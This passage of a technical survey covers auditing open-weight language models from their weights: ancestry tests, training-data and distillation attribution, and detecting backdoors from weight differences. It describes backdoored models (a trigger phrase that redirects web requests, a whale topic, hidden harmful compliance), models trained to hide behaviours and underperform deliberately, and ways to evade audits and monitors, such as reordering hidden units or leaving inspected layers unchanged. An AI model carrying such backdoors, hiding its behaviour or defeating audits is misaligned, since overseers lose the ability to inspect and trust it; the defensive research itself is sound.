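Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, starts with the embedding matrices. It takes the tokens that both vocabularies share and finds the rotation that best aligns one model's embeddings with the other's. It then looks for the reordering P of the embedding's d coordinates that comes closest to this rotation U, and scores their agreement by the trace of PUᵀ, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The p-value is

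p = d! · exp(−trace² / 2)

For d = 4,096, perfect agreement gives a trace of 4,096. The formula gives no evidence for traces up to about 245, but a trace of 250 gives a p-value of around 10⁻⁵⁵⁰. The comparison handles one pair of matrices at a time, so it doesn't need a machine that can run the model.

Zhang and Goldstein compared several methods on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models:

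| Method | Runs the models | AUC | Related pairs found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (compares the models' gradients) | Yes | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| REEF (compares internal activity) | Yes | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| HuRef | No | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| Standard deviation curves | No | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| MDIR | No | 1.000 | 100% |

The three methods that use only the weights did better than the two that run the models. None of the benchmark's models has a disguised attention layer, so these results apply to ordinary reuse, not to theft by someone who expects an audit.

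A fingerprint must also exclude whatever all trained models have in common. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, show how much this can matter. For each layer, they multiply the MLP's output matrix by its input matrix to get a square matrix M that maps the residual stream to itself. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change M, and neither does rescaling a unit's input weights if its output weights undo the rescaling.

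However, training pushes M towards a multiple of the identity matrix in independent models too. A score based only on this tendency had an AUC of 0.417 for ancestry, which is worse than guessing. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the shared part:

R = M − (trace(M) / d) · I

If M has rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), its trace is −4 and d is 2, so the shared part is −2 times the identity. Subtracting it leaves R with rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1). Thakur and Khoury scale R to length 1 and call the result the centred residual signature. To compare a model with a reference model, they match the two models' layers by their signatures and average the cosine similarities to get a score. They count the two as related if this score is higher than the reference model's score with every independently trained model in a comparison set.

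They tested the method on small GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters, using 21 related and 24 unrelated pairs. The lowest score for a descendant was 0.855, for a model from which they had removed 70% of the weights. The highest for an unrelated model was 0.004, and distilled models also scored close to zero. In a second experiment, they compared Llama-2-7B with ten public models:

| Model | Relation to Llama-2-7B | Score |
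|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Descendant | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Descendant | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Descendant, after extensive further training | 0.336 |
| Seven other models | Independent | At most 0.0004 |

The gap is very wide, but the formal evidence is modest because, with n independent models for comparison, the method guarantees only a p-value of at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.125 with seven models. Zhu and colleagues' shuffling argument needs no comparison set, so it gives much stronger guarantees where its assumptions hold. The advantage of the centred signature is that it still works after the hidden units are reordered and doesn't require running either model. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the units in fine-tunes of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, their score changed by less than 10⁻⁷, while plain cosine similarity between the weights lost over 93% of its signal.

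### Which model came first

All of these scores are symmetric, meaning that swapping the two models gives the same result. They can't distinguish a parent and its child from two children of the same parent. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) find the direction of descent by using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

Each model can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each weight. In a simple example, the parent is at (0, 0), its child at (1, 0) and the witness, a second child, at (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the witness are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and their cosine is 0.71 because both lead back towards the parent. The rule is therefore to compute this cosine from each of the two candidates and name the one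 with the lower value as the parent.

The rule works because fine-tunes for different purposes usually move the weights in nearly unrelated directions. Let ρ be the cosine between the child's update and the witness's, and let λ be the length of the child's update divided by the length of the witness's. The rule gives the right answer if ρ < λ/2. If the child's update is only a tenth as long as the witness's, the rule fails once ρ reaches 0.05.

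Li and colleagues tested the cosine rule on 176 language models in 16 families, each with one base model. With a single witness, the rule identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions. Almost half of the errors, 34 of 73, came from one family of very small models, SmolLM2-135M. Averaging over all available witnesses raised accuracy to 99.4%. A variant that compares the strongest directions from SVD reached 100% with all witnesses and picked out the base model in all 16 families. The whole evaluation took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

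Earlier methods tried to infer which model was the parent from properties of each model alone. To reconstruct a family tree, MoTHer joins models whose weights are close and decides which came first using kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain. A simple rule from Neural Phylogeny treats the model with the smaller weights as the parent. In Li and colleagues' comparison, each method identified the base model in only three of the 16 families. MoTHer correctly identified the parent in 74.4% of parent–child pairs, and the Neural Phylogeny rule did so in 76.9%. Li and colleagues did not test Neural Phylogeny's learned detector because it needs labelled examples.

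Reconstructing a complete family tree remains harder than telling which of two models is the parent. The method distinguished parent–child pairs from siblings with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. For a merged model, made by averaging two fine-tunes, it can usually tell that the model descends from the common base but doesn't identify the two fine-tunes. Li and colleagues took the true family relations from publishers' statements on Hugging Face, so they tested only models whose publishers had disclosed the parents, and they did not test deliberate tampering.

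### Disputes over undisclosed parents

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Within days, a group called HonestAGI published an analysis by Yoon and colleagues, who claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The standard deviation curves of the two models had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the technology site TMTPost that the accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

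Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge. The lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", in a statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It described Pangu Pro MoE as the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The lab also acknowledged using other developers' open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Someone later deleted HonestAGI's analysis from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

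The correlation is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove shared ancestry. Shuffling hidden units leaves the standard deviation of a matrix unchanged, so shuffled copies can't provide a baseline for the correlation between independent models. That baseline has to come from other models, and Yoon and colleagues had only twelve, including several from the same family. Within the Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. A match between individual hidden units or embeddings would be much stronger evidence, because similar design choices can produce similar curves but not the same random arrangement.

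A South Korean dispute in January 2026 shows that a similarity score can easily mislead. Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Psionic AI, claimed that the Korean company Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was competing in a government project that required teams to train their models from scratch. Ko cited a cosine similarity of 96.8% between certain LayerNorm parameters, the learned scales that a model applies when it normalises the residual vector. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Upstage held a public session the next day and disclosed its training records. Its head, Kim Sung-hoon, argued that this similarity would be high for any two models. Ko apologised a day later for raising the matter before checking it further.

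A simple calculation confirms Kim's objection. Developers normally start these scales at 1, and the scales tend to stay positive. Two unrelated lists of scales, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, have an expected cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 96%. As with Thakur and Khoury's signatures, the auditor has to remove the part that all models share. Ko's own page, *solar vs glm*, gives a correlation of about 1.0 between GLM and INTELLECT, which derives from GLM, and 0.02 between GLM and Phi, an independent model. The page concludes that LayerNorm parameters alone can't decide whether one model derives from another.

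Shared code is not evidence of shared weights. Digital Today reports that Upstage reused parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase in the software that runs its model, which the licence permits, and then corrected the attribution.

### Disguised descendants and missing parents

Someone who hides a model's parentage can defeat the simpler tests. Zhu and colleagues made a disguised copy of Llama 2 that gives the same outputs as the original, and compared it with Llama 2:

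| Test | Undisguised fine-tunes | Disguised copy of Llama 2 | Independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef's three similarity scores | 0.99 to 1.0 | 0.08 to 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Weight matching (exact p-value) | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.52 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Robust test | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.05 to 0.94 |

Only the robust test still recognised Zhu and colleagues' disguised copy. Thakur and Khoury concede that one kind of disguise would destroy their centred signature, but they argue that it would also change the outputs of Llama-style models. Zhu and colleagues' copy is a counterexample, so the centred signature would probably fail to detect it. Thakur and Khoury also tried training a small network to evade their score. The network lost 1.5% of its performance when its score reached the decision threshold, and 12% when the score was reliably below it. Zhang and Goldstein accept that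 some combinations of changes may escape MDIR. An auditor who suspects concealment should therefore use the robust test, although nobody has proved that it works against every disguise.

A positive result shows that two models share starting weights, but the publisher may have had a licence to use them, or both models may descend from a third. Zhang and Goldstein also count two models as related if their developers happened to start from the same random seed.

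Every ancestry test needs a candidate model to compare with. If the parent is private or its developer has withdrawn it, the auditor can't make the comparison, and the suspect model will look independent of every model tested. Tests on weights can therefore rule out descent from particular models, but they can't prove that a developer trained a model from scratch. Upstage had to open its training records to support its claim that it had done so.

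## What weights reveal about training data and distillation

Ancestry tests show where a model's weights came from, but not what text its developer trained it on. Developers usually keep that text private, but it may include copyrighted work, personal information, or the benchmark questions used to score the model. Outsiders can look for traces of the text in the weights, or in the model's output when they run it.

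### Finding public text that matches a weight difference

Every training example moves the weights in some direction, and a fine-tune's weight difference is roughly the sum of those moves. An auditor who has both models can therefore search public text for examples whose moves would add up to the same difference. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* introduces a method for this search, called SELECT. Besides the two models and a large collection of public text, it assumes that the auditor knows which optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) the developer used. It has four steps:

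1. Run the fine-tuned model on every public text to label it, for example as sports or business news.
2. For each labelled text, calculate the direction in which training on it would move the weights. To save work, SELECT uses only the last layer and compresses each direction to 4,096 numbers.
3. Repeat the calculation at several points on the straight line between the base and the fine-tuned weights, because the directions change as training proceeds.
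4. Build up a set one text at a time, always adding the text that best keeps the running total pointing along the weight difference.

The last step matters because the texts that match best individually tend to resemble each other. Suppose the weight difference points along (1, 1). Two near-identical texts would each move the weights by (4, 2), and a third would move them by (1, 3). Each of the first two is a better match than the third, but together they move the weights by (8, 4), which is no closer to the target direction than (4, 2). Combining one of them with the third gives (5, 5), which matches the target direction exactly.

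To test SELECT, its developers fine-tuned GPT-2 on three classification tasks, used the method to pick 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and trained a new model on those passages:

| Task | Random passages | Passages picked by SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 4 classes | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia topics, 14 classes | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

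Picking the best individual matches for the news task gave only 48.0%, which is worse than picking at random.

SELECT finds a useful substitute for the training data, not the data itself. For the news task, the passages it picked had a measured distance of 1.07 from the real training set, compared with 1.11 for random passages and 0.685 for a sample of the real examples. When the public collection contained some of the real data, SELECT's picks got closer to the real set as that share grew, but part of this improvement must come from having more real data to pick. The results also depend heavily on the collection. Accuracy on the news task was 79% with Wikipedia passages but 36% with film reviews. An auditor can therefore learn roughly what kind of text would produce a given fine-tune, but can't tell whether the developer used a particular document.

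### The size and subject of a fine-tuning set

Static analysis can sometimes show how many examples went into a fine-tune. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, studied LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Adapters trained on fewer images had larger weight changes, probably because a model overfits a small set sooner. Their method has three steps:

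1. Fine-tune reference adapters on sets of known size, 90 of them in the main experiments.
2. For each layer of the suspect adapter, find the reference adapter with the most similar singular values in that layer.
3. Let each layer vote for the size of its match, and take the most common answer.

When an adapter was trained on one to six images, the estimate of that number was off by 0.36 images on average and exactly right 69% of the time. When the choice was between 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 images, accuracy was 86%. These figures depend on having reference adapters made with a similar recipe. Evasion is also easy, since flipping some training images left to right cut accuracy from 86% to 60%. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) reports 73% accuracy on a similar task, also with an image generator. Neither paper estimated the size of a text dataset.

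Weights also contain some information about the subject of the training data, but much less for text than for images. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to identify attributes of the training data from the singular vectors and values of adapters. Its AUC was 0.90 for facial features in photographs and 0.61 for emotions in written comments. For 2,000 language-model adapters, the best method in *Learning on LoRAs* was 62.5% accurate at identifying which data sources were used in training, although similar methods predicted the adapters' test scores almost perfectly.

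In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters on 18 datasets from five subject areas, including medicine and code, and tested whether a classifier could identify the subject area of an unseen dataset from an adapter's weights or behaviour. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 42% of the time using weight statistics, 61% using internal activity and 64% using generated text. Accounting for the two adapters per dataset, the uncertainty range for the 42% is 19% to 64%, so that result could be chance. The weight statistics left out the directions of the weight changes, which may contain more information.

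The classifier did much better when it had already seen an adapter from the same dataset. It then identified other adapters from that dataset every time from their weights, even if they were trained on a different sample of it. An auditor who suspects a particular dataset could therefore fine-tune a model on it and compare the resulting weights with the released ones. However, Rane kept everything but the data constant in these tests. When the rank of the adapters rose from 16 to 64, the classifier for subject areas labelled all five test adapters as medical.

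A recent alternative is to give a network's raw weights to a strong language model and ask what the network was trained on. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small models, trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. In the experiment Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra named the right language in all six attempts, but that experiment used different networks and did not control for lucky guesses.

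### Extracting memorised text

Running the model can produce much stronger evidence, because some models reproduce their training text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely. It produced almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given the first few words.

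Short passages are less convincing evidence because a good model can often guess how a sentence ends. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each suspected passage with similar control passages that the developer cannot have used, such as Wikipedia entries written after training. They calculate the probability that the model continues each passage word for word. The p-value uses the same formula as the permutation test for ancestry, with control passages in place of shuffled copies, and is valid only if the controls are comparable to the suspected passages. OLMo 2 32B correctly continued unseen Wikipedia passages for ten tokens about 24% as often as passages from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction.

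With published weights, an auditor can calculate the exact probability that a model will generate a given passage, instead of sampling until the text appears. For 50-token passages from books, the threshold for counting a passage as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage above that threshold can count as memorised even if it is too unlikely for anyone to obtain by sampling.

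Failing to extract a text from a model is very weak evidence that the text was absent from its training data. Models memorise only part of their training data, and a different prompt might extract text that the first one did not. Cooper and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from a low extraction score.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular text was in the training data, even if the model can't reproduce it. The usual evidence is that a model assigns a slightly higher probability to text it was trained on. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), much of the reported success on language models is an artefact of how researchers built the test sets. For instance, if all the training texts in a test set are older than the texts not used in training, a method can tell the two groups apart by age alone.

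Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by re-running a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, whose data and recipe are public. They matched documents in pairs and inserted only one from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The official model, trained on identical data apart from the insertions, served as the reference, which gave them an exact comparison that an outside auditor could never have.

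Even so, a single exposure was hard to detect. With the reference, the test had an AUC of 0.767, while tests without one stayed within 0.07 of chance. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the basic test with the reference caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Setting a separate threshold for each document type and using a refined score raised that to 31.4%. The test caught most documents once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times.

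Because the basic test detects only 3.8% of the documents that a developer used, a negative result is almost no evidence that a document was not used. If an auditor initially thinks it equally likely that the developer did or did not use a document, a positive result raises the probability of use from 50% to 79%, but a negative result lowers it only to 49%.

Testing a whole collection is far easier than testing a single document, because the auditor can combine many weak signals. With the perfect reference, 13 pairs of documents were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a 5% false positive rate. With the checkpoint from before this stage of training, which an outsider could actually download, it took 87 pairs. The auditor also needs comparable documents that the developer did not use, and nobody has randomly held out documents for this purpose.

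A dishonest developer can alter training data so that membership tests give the wrong answer for a chosen text. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Really is a Member?*, and the tests performed well below chance. To show that a text was absent, an auditor needs the training data itself or a proof from the developer of what the data contained.

### Distillation and resemblance

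Distillation adds another kind of undisclosed training data, the outputs of someone else's model. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights, so if it starts from random weights, ancestry tests correctly classify the two models as independent. If it starts from an open-weight base model, the tests identify that base but not the teacher. DeepSeek's R1 distillations, for example, started from Qwen and Llama models, so ancestry tests would trace them to Alibaba and Meta rather than DeepSeek. The remaining evidence of the teacher is in the student's behavior.

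*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares two models' behaviour on 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is". For each prompt, it takes the 20 tokens that score highest near the end of each network and divides the number of tokens the two lists share by the number of distinct tokens across them. Two lists with ten tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. The models' similarity is the average score over all prompts. A corrected score subtracts the overlap between answers to unrelated prompts, which comes from common words.

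| Relationship between the models | Similarity | Corrected | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Fine-tune and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Larger and smaller models of one family | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| None that anyone has documented | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

The two models in the first row share no weights and neither learned from the other, yet they resemble each other more than fine-tunes resemble their bases. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove copying. The same effect appeared between models from different organisations that had trained on the same public dataset, so two developers who collect much the same web pages could end up with similar models.

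The top two rows are based on three pairs each, and Wu and colleagues warn that the categories overlap too much for the averages to serve as thresholds. They also tried to identify the base model of each of five R1 distillations from 33 candidates. The true base ranked first once and second four times, usually behind a closely related model. They recommend the method for narrowing down a list of candidates, not as "standalone proof of a specific training history".

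### Identifying a teacher

Better evidence is available if the auditor has an earlier version of the student. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers from each candidate teacher and measure how well the student predicts them, compared with the earlier version:

score = error of the earlier version − error of the student

The error here is the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose the error on teacher A's answers falls from 1.4 for the earlier version to 0.9 for the student, and the error on teacher B's answers falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The student predicts B's answers better only because they are easier to predict. Its error fell by 0.5 on A's answers and 0.1 on B's, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

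Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 students they had distilled themselves, with four candidate teachers. The score identified the right teacher for every student. Without the earlier version, the student's raw error never identified GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-8B when either was the right teacher. Each student in the experiments had one teacher, used in the last stage of training. Real developers may use several teachers, and the candidate teachers may have learned from each other.

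Other methods need only the student's text. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports identifying DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of every public descendant tested, even after other groups had trained those models further. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes a classifier that attributed 63% to 94% of the texts from six distilled models to their known teachers. The classifier also attributed 85% of Kimi-K2.6's texts and 94% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's to Claude, and 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT.

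No teacher is publicly established for those last three models, and the paper reports only a resemblance. The classifier could only label a model as GPT, Claude or Gemini. A model could also pick up Claude's habits from web pages containing Claude's writing, or from a third model trained on that writing. These results justify asking a developer questions, but they don't show that the developer collected Claude's outputs on purpose.

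If a developer reuses another developer's weights, an outsider can detect the match by comparing the two files, often with a p-value too small for software to represent. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is harder to establish because the resemblance it leaves depends on the choice of candidates and has several innocent explanations. The teacher model's owner is in a better position than an outsider because it may have logs of who sent the queries. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) proposes that the owner also prepare in advance by choosing the teacher's words so that any student trained on them carries a detectable signal. An outsider who has only the student's weights can neither confirm nor refute an accusation of distillation, including those made in the US Congress.

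## Reading what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has identified a release's base model can ask what fine-tuning changed, which is a narrower question than what the developer trained on. Several methods try to describe that change from the difference between the two models' weights, and some of them require running the released model.

### What the subtraction shows at once

A matrix whose weight difference is zero did not change. Some LoRA adapters, for example, alter only attention matrices, and the subtraction proves that every MLP is intact. For the matrices that did change, the usual measure of distance is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. SVD adds the rank and the share of the change that lies in its strongest piece:

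share = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The toy weight difference in the first section had gains of 5 and 0.5, so its strongest piece accounts for 25/25.25, or 99%, of the change.

The size of a weight change is a poor indicator of how dangerous the change is. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, compared harmless fine-tunes with ones that taught models to comply with harmful requests. The norm of the weight change separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.64 to 0.74, depending on the test. Norms grow with the amount of training, whatever its purpose, and also depend on how the file orders the hidden units. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the hidden units of a backdoored model, its outputs stayed exactly the same, but the weight difference became large in every direction.

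### Watching the strongest directions

*Watch the Weights* describes a two-step method, and only the second step requires running the model. The auditor first subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's for each matrix that writes to the residual stream, applies SVD to the difference, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions, or 40 per layer. The auditor then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary text. For each direction, software tracks the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations so far, and flags any input whose similarity falls outside that range.

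False alarms become rarer as the software processes more text. If n harmless inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the replies to prompts containing the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary text. False positive rates stayed below 1%. These figures apply to monitoring a model in use. An auditor examining a release beforehand has no prompts containing the trigger, and the monitor can't reveal a backdoor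 that no input activates.

The same directions can still show what a developer emphasised. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through three public models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the transcripts that scored highest and lowest along each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. Qwen also used emoji in half of 50 replies where they would be suitable, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But the directions can miss topics in the training data. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's public fine-tuning data, yet none of OLMo's directions concerned politics.

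The success of an audit also depends on how the developer trained the behaviour. AuditBench is a set of 56 models, each of which researchers trained to have one of 14 worrying behaviours and not to admit it. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* describes an attempt to audit such models using only the strongest piece of each weight difference. The audits succeeded 85% to 98% of the time when the models had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but only 18% to 38% of the time, close to the baseline, when they had learned it from example conversations.

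### Translating directions into words

Projecting a direction x onto the vocabulary requires no traffic, but it assumes that later layers leave the direction unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues corrected for those layers with a J-lens, a matrix J that estimates how a small change at one layer shifts the residual vector at the end of the network. They score Jx instead of x. The lens has to be fitted once per base model, by running that model on ordinary text. This is a Level 2 method because it never runs the suspect model.

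They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them trained in two ways, and made a second version of each to evade methods that run the model. With a refined lens called J++, a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten of 72,558 in 11 of the 12 cases. An auditor would still have to recognise that word among the others. For a backdoor that made the model bring up whales, "whale" ranked first, and the rest of the top ten were function words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "who".

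The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word for four methods and four versions of that backdoor:

| Method | Runs the suspect | Ordinary version | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | Hidden units reordered | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, plain projection | No | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, J++ lens | No | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
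| Internal activity on ordinary text | Yes | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Next-token scores on ordinary text | Yes | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Each disguise defeats only one of the two families of methods, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both. Matching the hidden units, as in the ancestry tests, might undo the reordering before the subtraction. It would not help with the last version, where the matrices that write to the residual stream are identical to the base model's.

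A high rank also doesn't establish that a trigger exists. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA version, these words ranked just as high for a harmless control model that had learned to refuse the same requests. An inspector could tell from the weights that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not whether it made refusal more or less likely, or under what condition. The test was fairly easy, because backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large commercial fine-tune with a few poisoned examples, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate training data.

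### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, asked the fine-tuned model itself. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of a base model, each with a known hidden topic.
2. Train one extra LoRA adapter that, when attached to any of these copies, makes it name its topic.
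3. Attach the adapter to an unfamiliar fine-tune of the same base and ask what topic it was trained on.

The third step runs the suspect model with an adapter added. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tunes that each brought up a topic only after a secret code, and held back 100 for testing. For Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for closeness to the true topic, compared with 1.21 when the same models were asked without the adapter. The method failed to recover the secret code in all 100 tests on each of five models. It also failed on unfamiliar kinds of change. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on models fine-tuned on news stories, little better than asking without an adapter.

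In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader results with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and several hundred training fine-tunes of many kinds. On AuditBench, an AI investigator using their adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The scoring was generous, as the investigator had ten guesses per model.

They also tried nine models covertly trained to answer encrypted harmful requests but otherwise behave normally. The adapter exposed the missing refusals in seven of them at least once, but never mentioned encryption. False reports are a serious problem. The adapter described deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from two models that did this, but also in 16% of answers from models that didn't. Such a self-description can suggest what to test next, but is weak evidence by itself.

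### From a weight difference to a verdict

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a complete static audit, from subtracting the weights to reaching a verdict, with enough clean models to estimate its false positive rate. In the scenario, a team has a trusted base model that writes code and receives a fine-tuned update from a supplier. The team also has a brief, a few sentences describing the changes it requested.

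The base was a version of Gemma 3 270M, which has only 270 million parameters. The main backdoor redirected web requests. If a prompt contained a secret phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial", the model replaced an address like billing.northwind.test with billing.northwind.invalid. The audit has four steps:

1. A script takes the strongest directions of each weight difference, projects them onto the vocabulary and lists the 40 tokens that stand out most.
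2. The script then takes the 115 different tokens that occur in the answers to six example tasks. It feeds each token's embedding to the MLP of the last layer, once with the old weights and once with the new, and lists the five tokens that the change favours most. The 40 most unusual results form a second table.
3. For every row, the script counts how many clean fine-tunes, made by the team itself, show the same thing.
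4. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, reads the resulting page, the example tasks and the brief. It reports up to three findings and gives a probability that the update does something security-relevant outside the brief. Above 50%, the update counts as flagged.

No text passes through either the base or the update, although the second step does evaluate one MLP on single embeddings.

In row 41 of one backdoored update's page, the update raises "invalid" at the token "test". "Invalid" scores 9.0 standard deviations above the vocabulary average, and four other spellings of the word rank next. None of 22 clean fine-tunes raises "invalid" there. The row's overall unusualness score, 9.9, is unremarkable, since the top rows of clean fine-tunes range from 5.8 to 14.2. The row stands out for its meaning, because every address in the example tasks ends in "test" and changing that to "invalid" would send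 requests somewhere else. GPT-6 Astra drew that conclusion and put the probability of a problem at 93%. The page contains no trace of the secret phrase.

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and described the change correctly in all 40. It flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%), and with 95% confidence the true false positive rate is below 4.1%. If 10 of 1,000 updates had this backdoor, the audit would flag eight or nine of them and about 22 clean ones, so a flag would justify further investigation but not an accusation.

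Bulut then tested what the verdicts depended on by removing rows from the pages. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates when the rows about "invalid" were removed, but flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were removed instead. The verdicts therefore depended on the rows about "invalid" and not on some general oddity of the pages.

### Requested changes and malicious ones

The brief had almost as strong an effect as the evidence. When the brief permitted requests to go to addresses under .invalid, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47 updates. For the update with row 41, it reported the same replacement as before but lowered the probability from 93% to 5%. When the brief permitted a move to a different domain, the model flagged 42 of the 47.

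These verdicts make sense, because a company moving its servers may well ask a supplier to change addresses in this way. The weights can show that a model redirects requests, but whether that is sabotage depends on what the customer ordered. Likewise, a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce much the same word list as Petrowitsch and colleagues' whale backdoor.

Bulut assumes that the brief is correct, which is reasonable if the customer wrote it. An auditor of a public release may have only the publisher's description, and a malicious publisher could write one that makes the backdoor look like part of the model's intended purpose. A regulator would then need its own standard for which changes are unacceptable whatever their stated purpose.

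### How much the language model and the weights contribute

A simple script did nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra. It flags a page if a row about part of an address strongly raises a word that is absent from the example answers. The script also caught 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Across all the tests with different briefs and kinds of clean update, balanced accuracy was 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 88.8% for the script, a difference that could be due to chance. Detection therefore depends mostly on how the page is produced, but the reader also matters, since a smaller open-weight model flagged none of the backdoored updates.

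Running the suspect was more effective than reading its weights. In this comparison, the base and the update each process the six example tasks and their answers once, without the secret phrase, and a script lists the tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely. GPT-6 Astra then reads this list instead of the page made from the weights:

| Updates | Flagged from the weights | Flagged after running both models |
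|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes from the same sets | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference between 40 and 46 for full fine-tunes is not statistically significant, but the difference for adapters is very large. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last layer's MLP was the same as in the base model and the second table was empty. An attacker could deliberately get the same protection by leaving that MLP unchanged.

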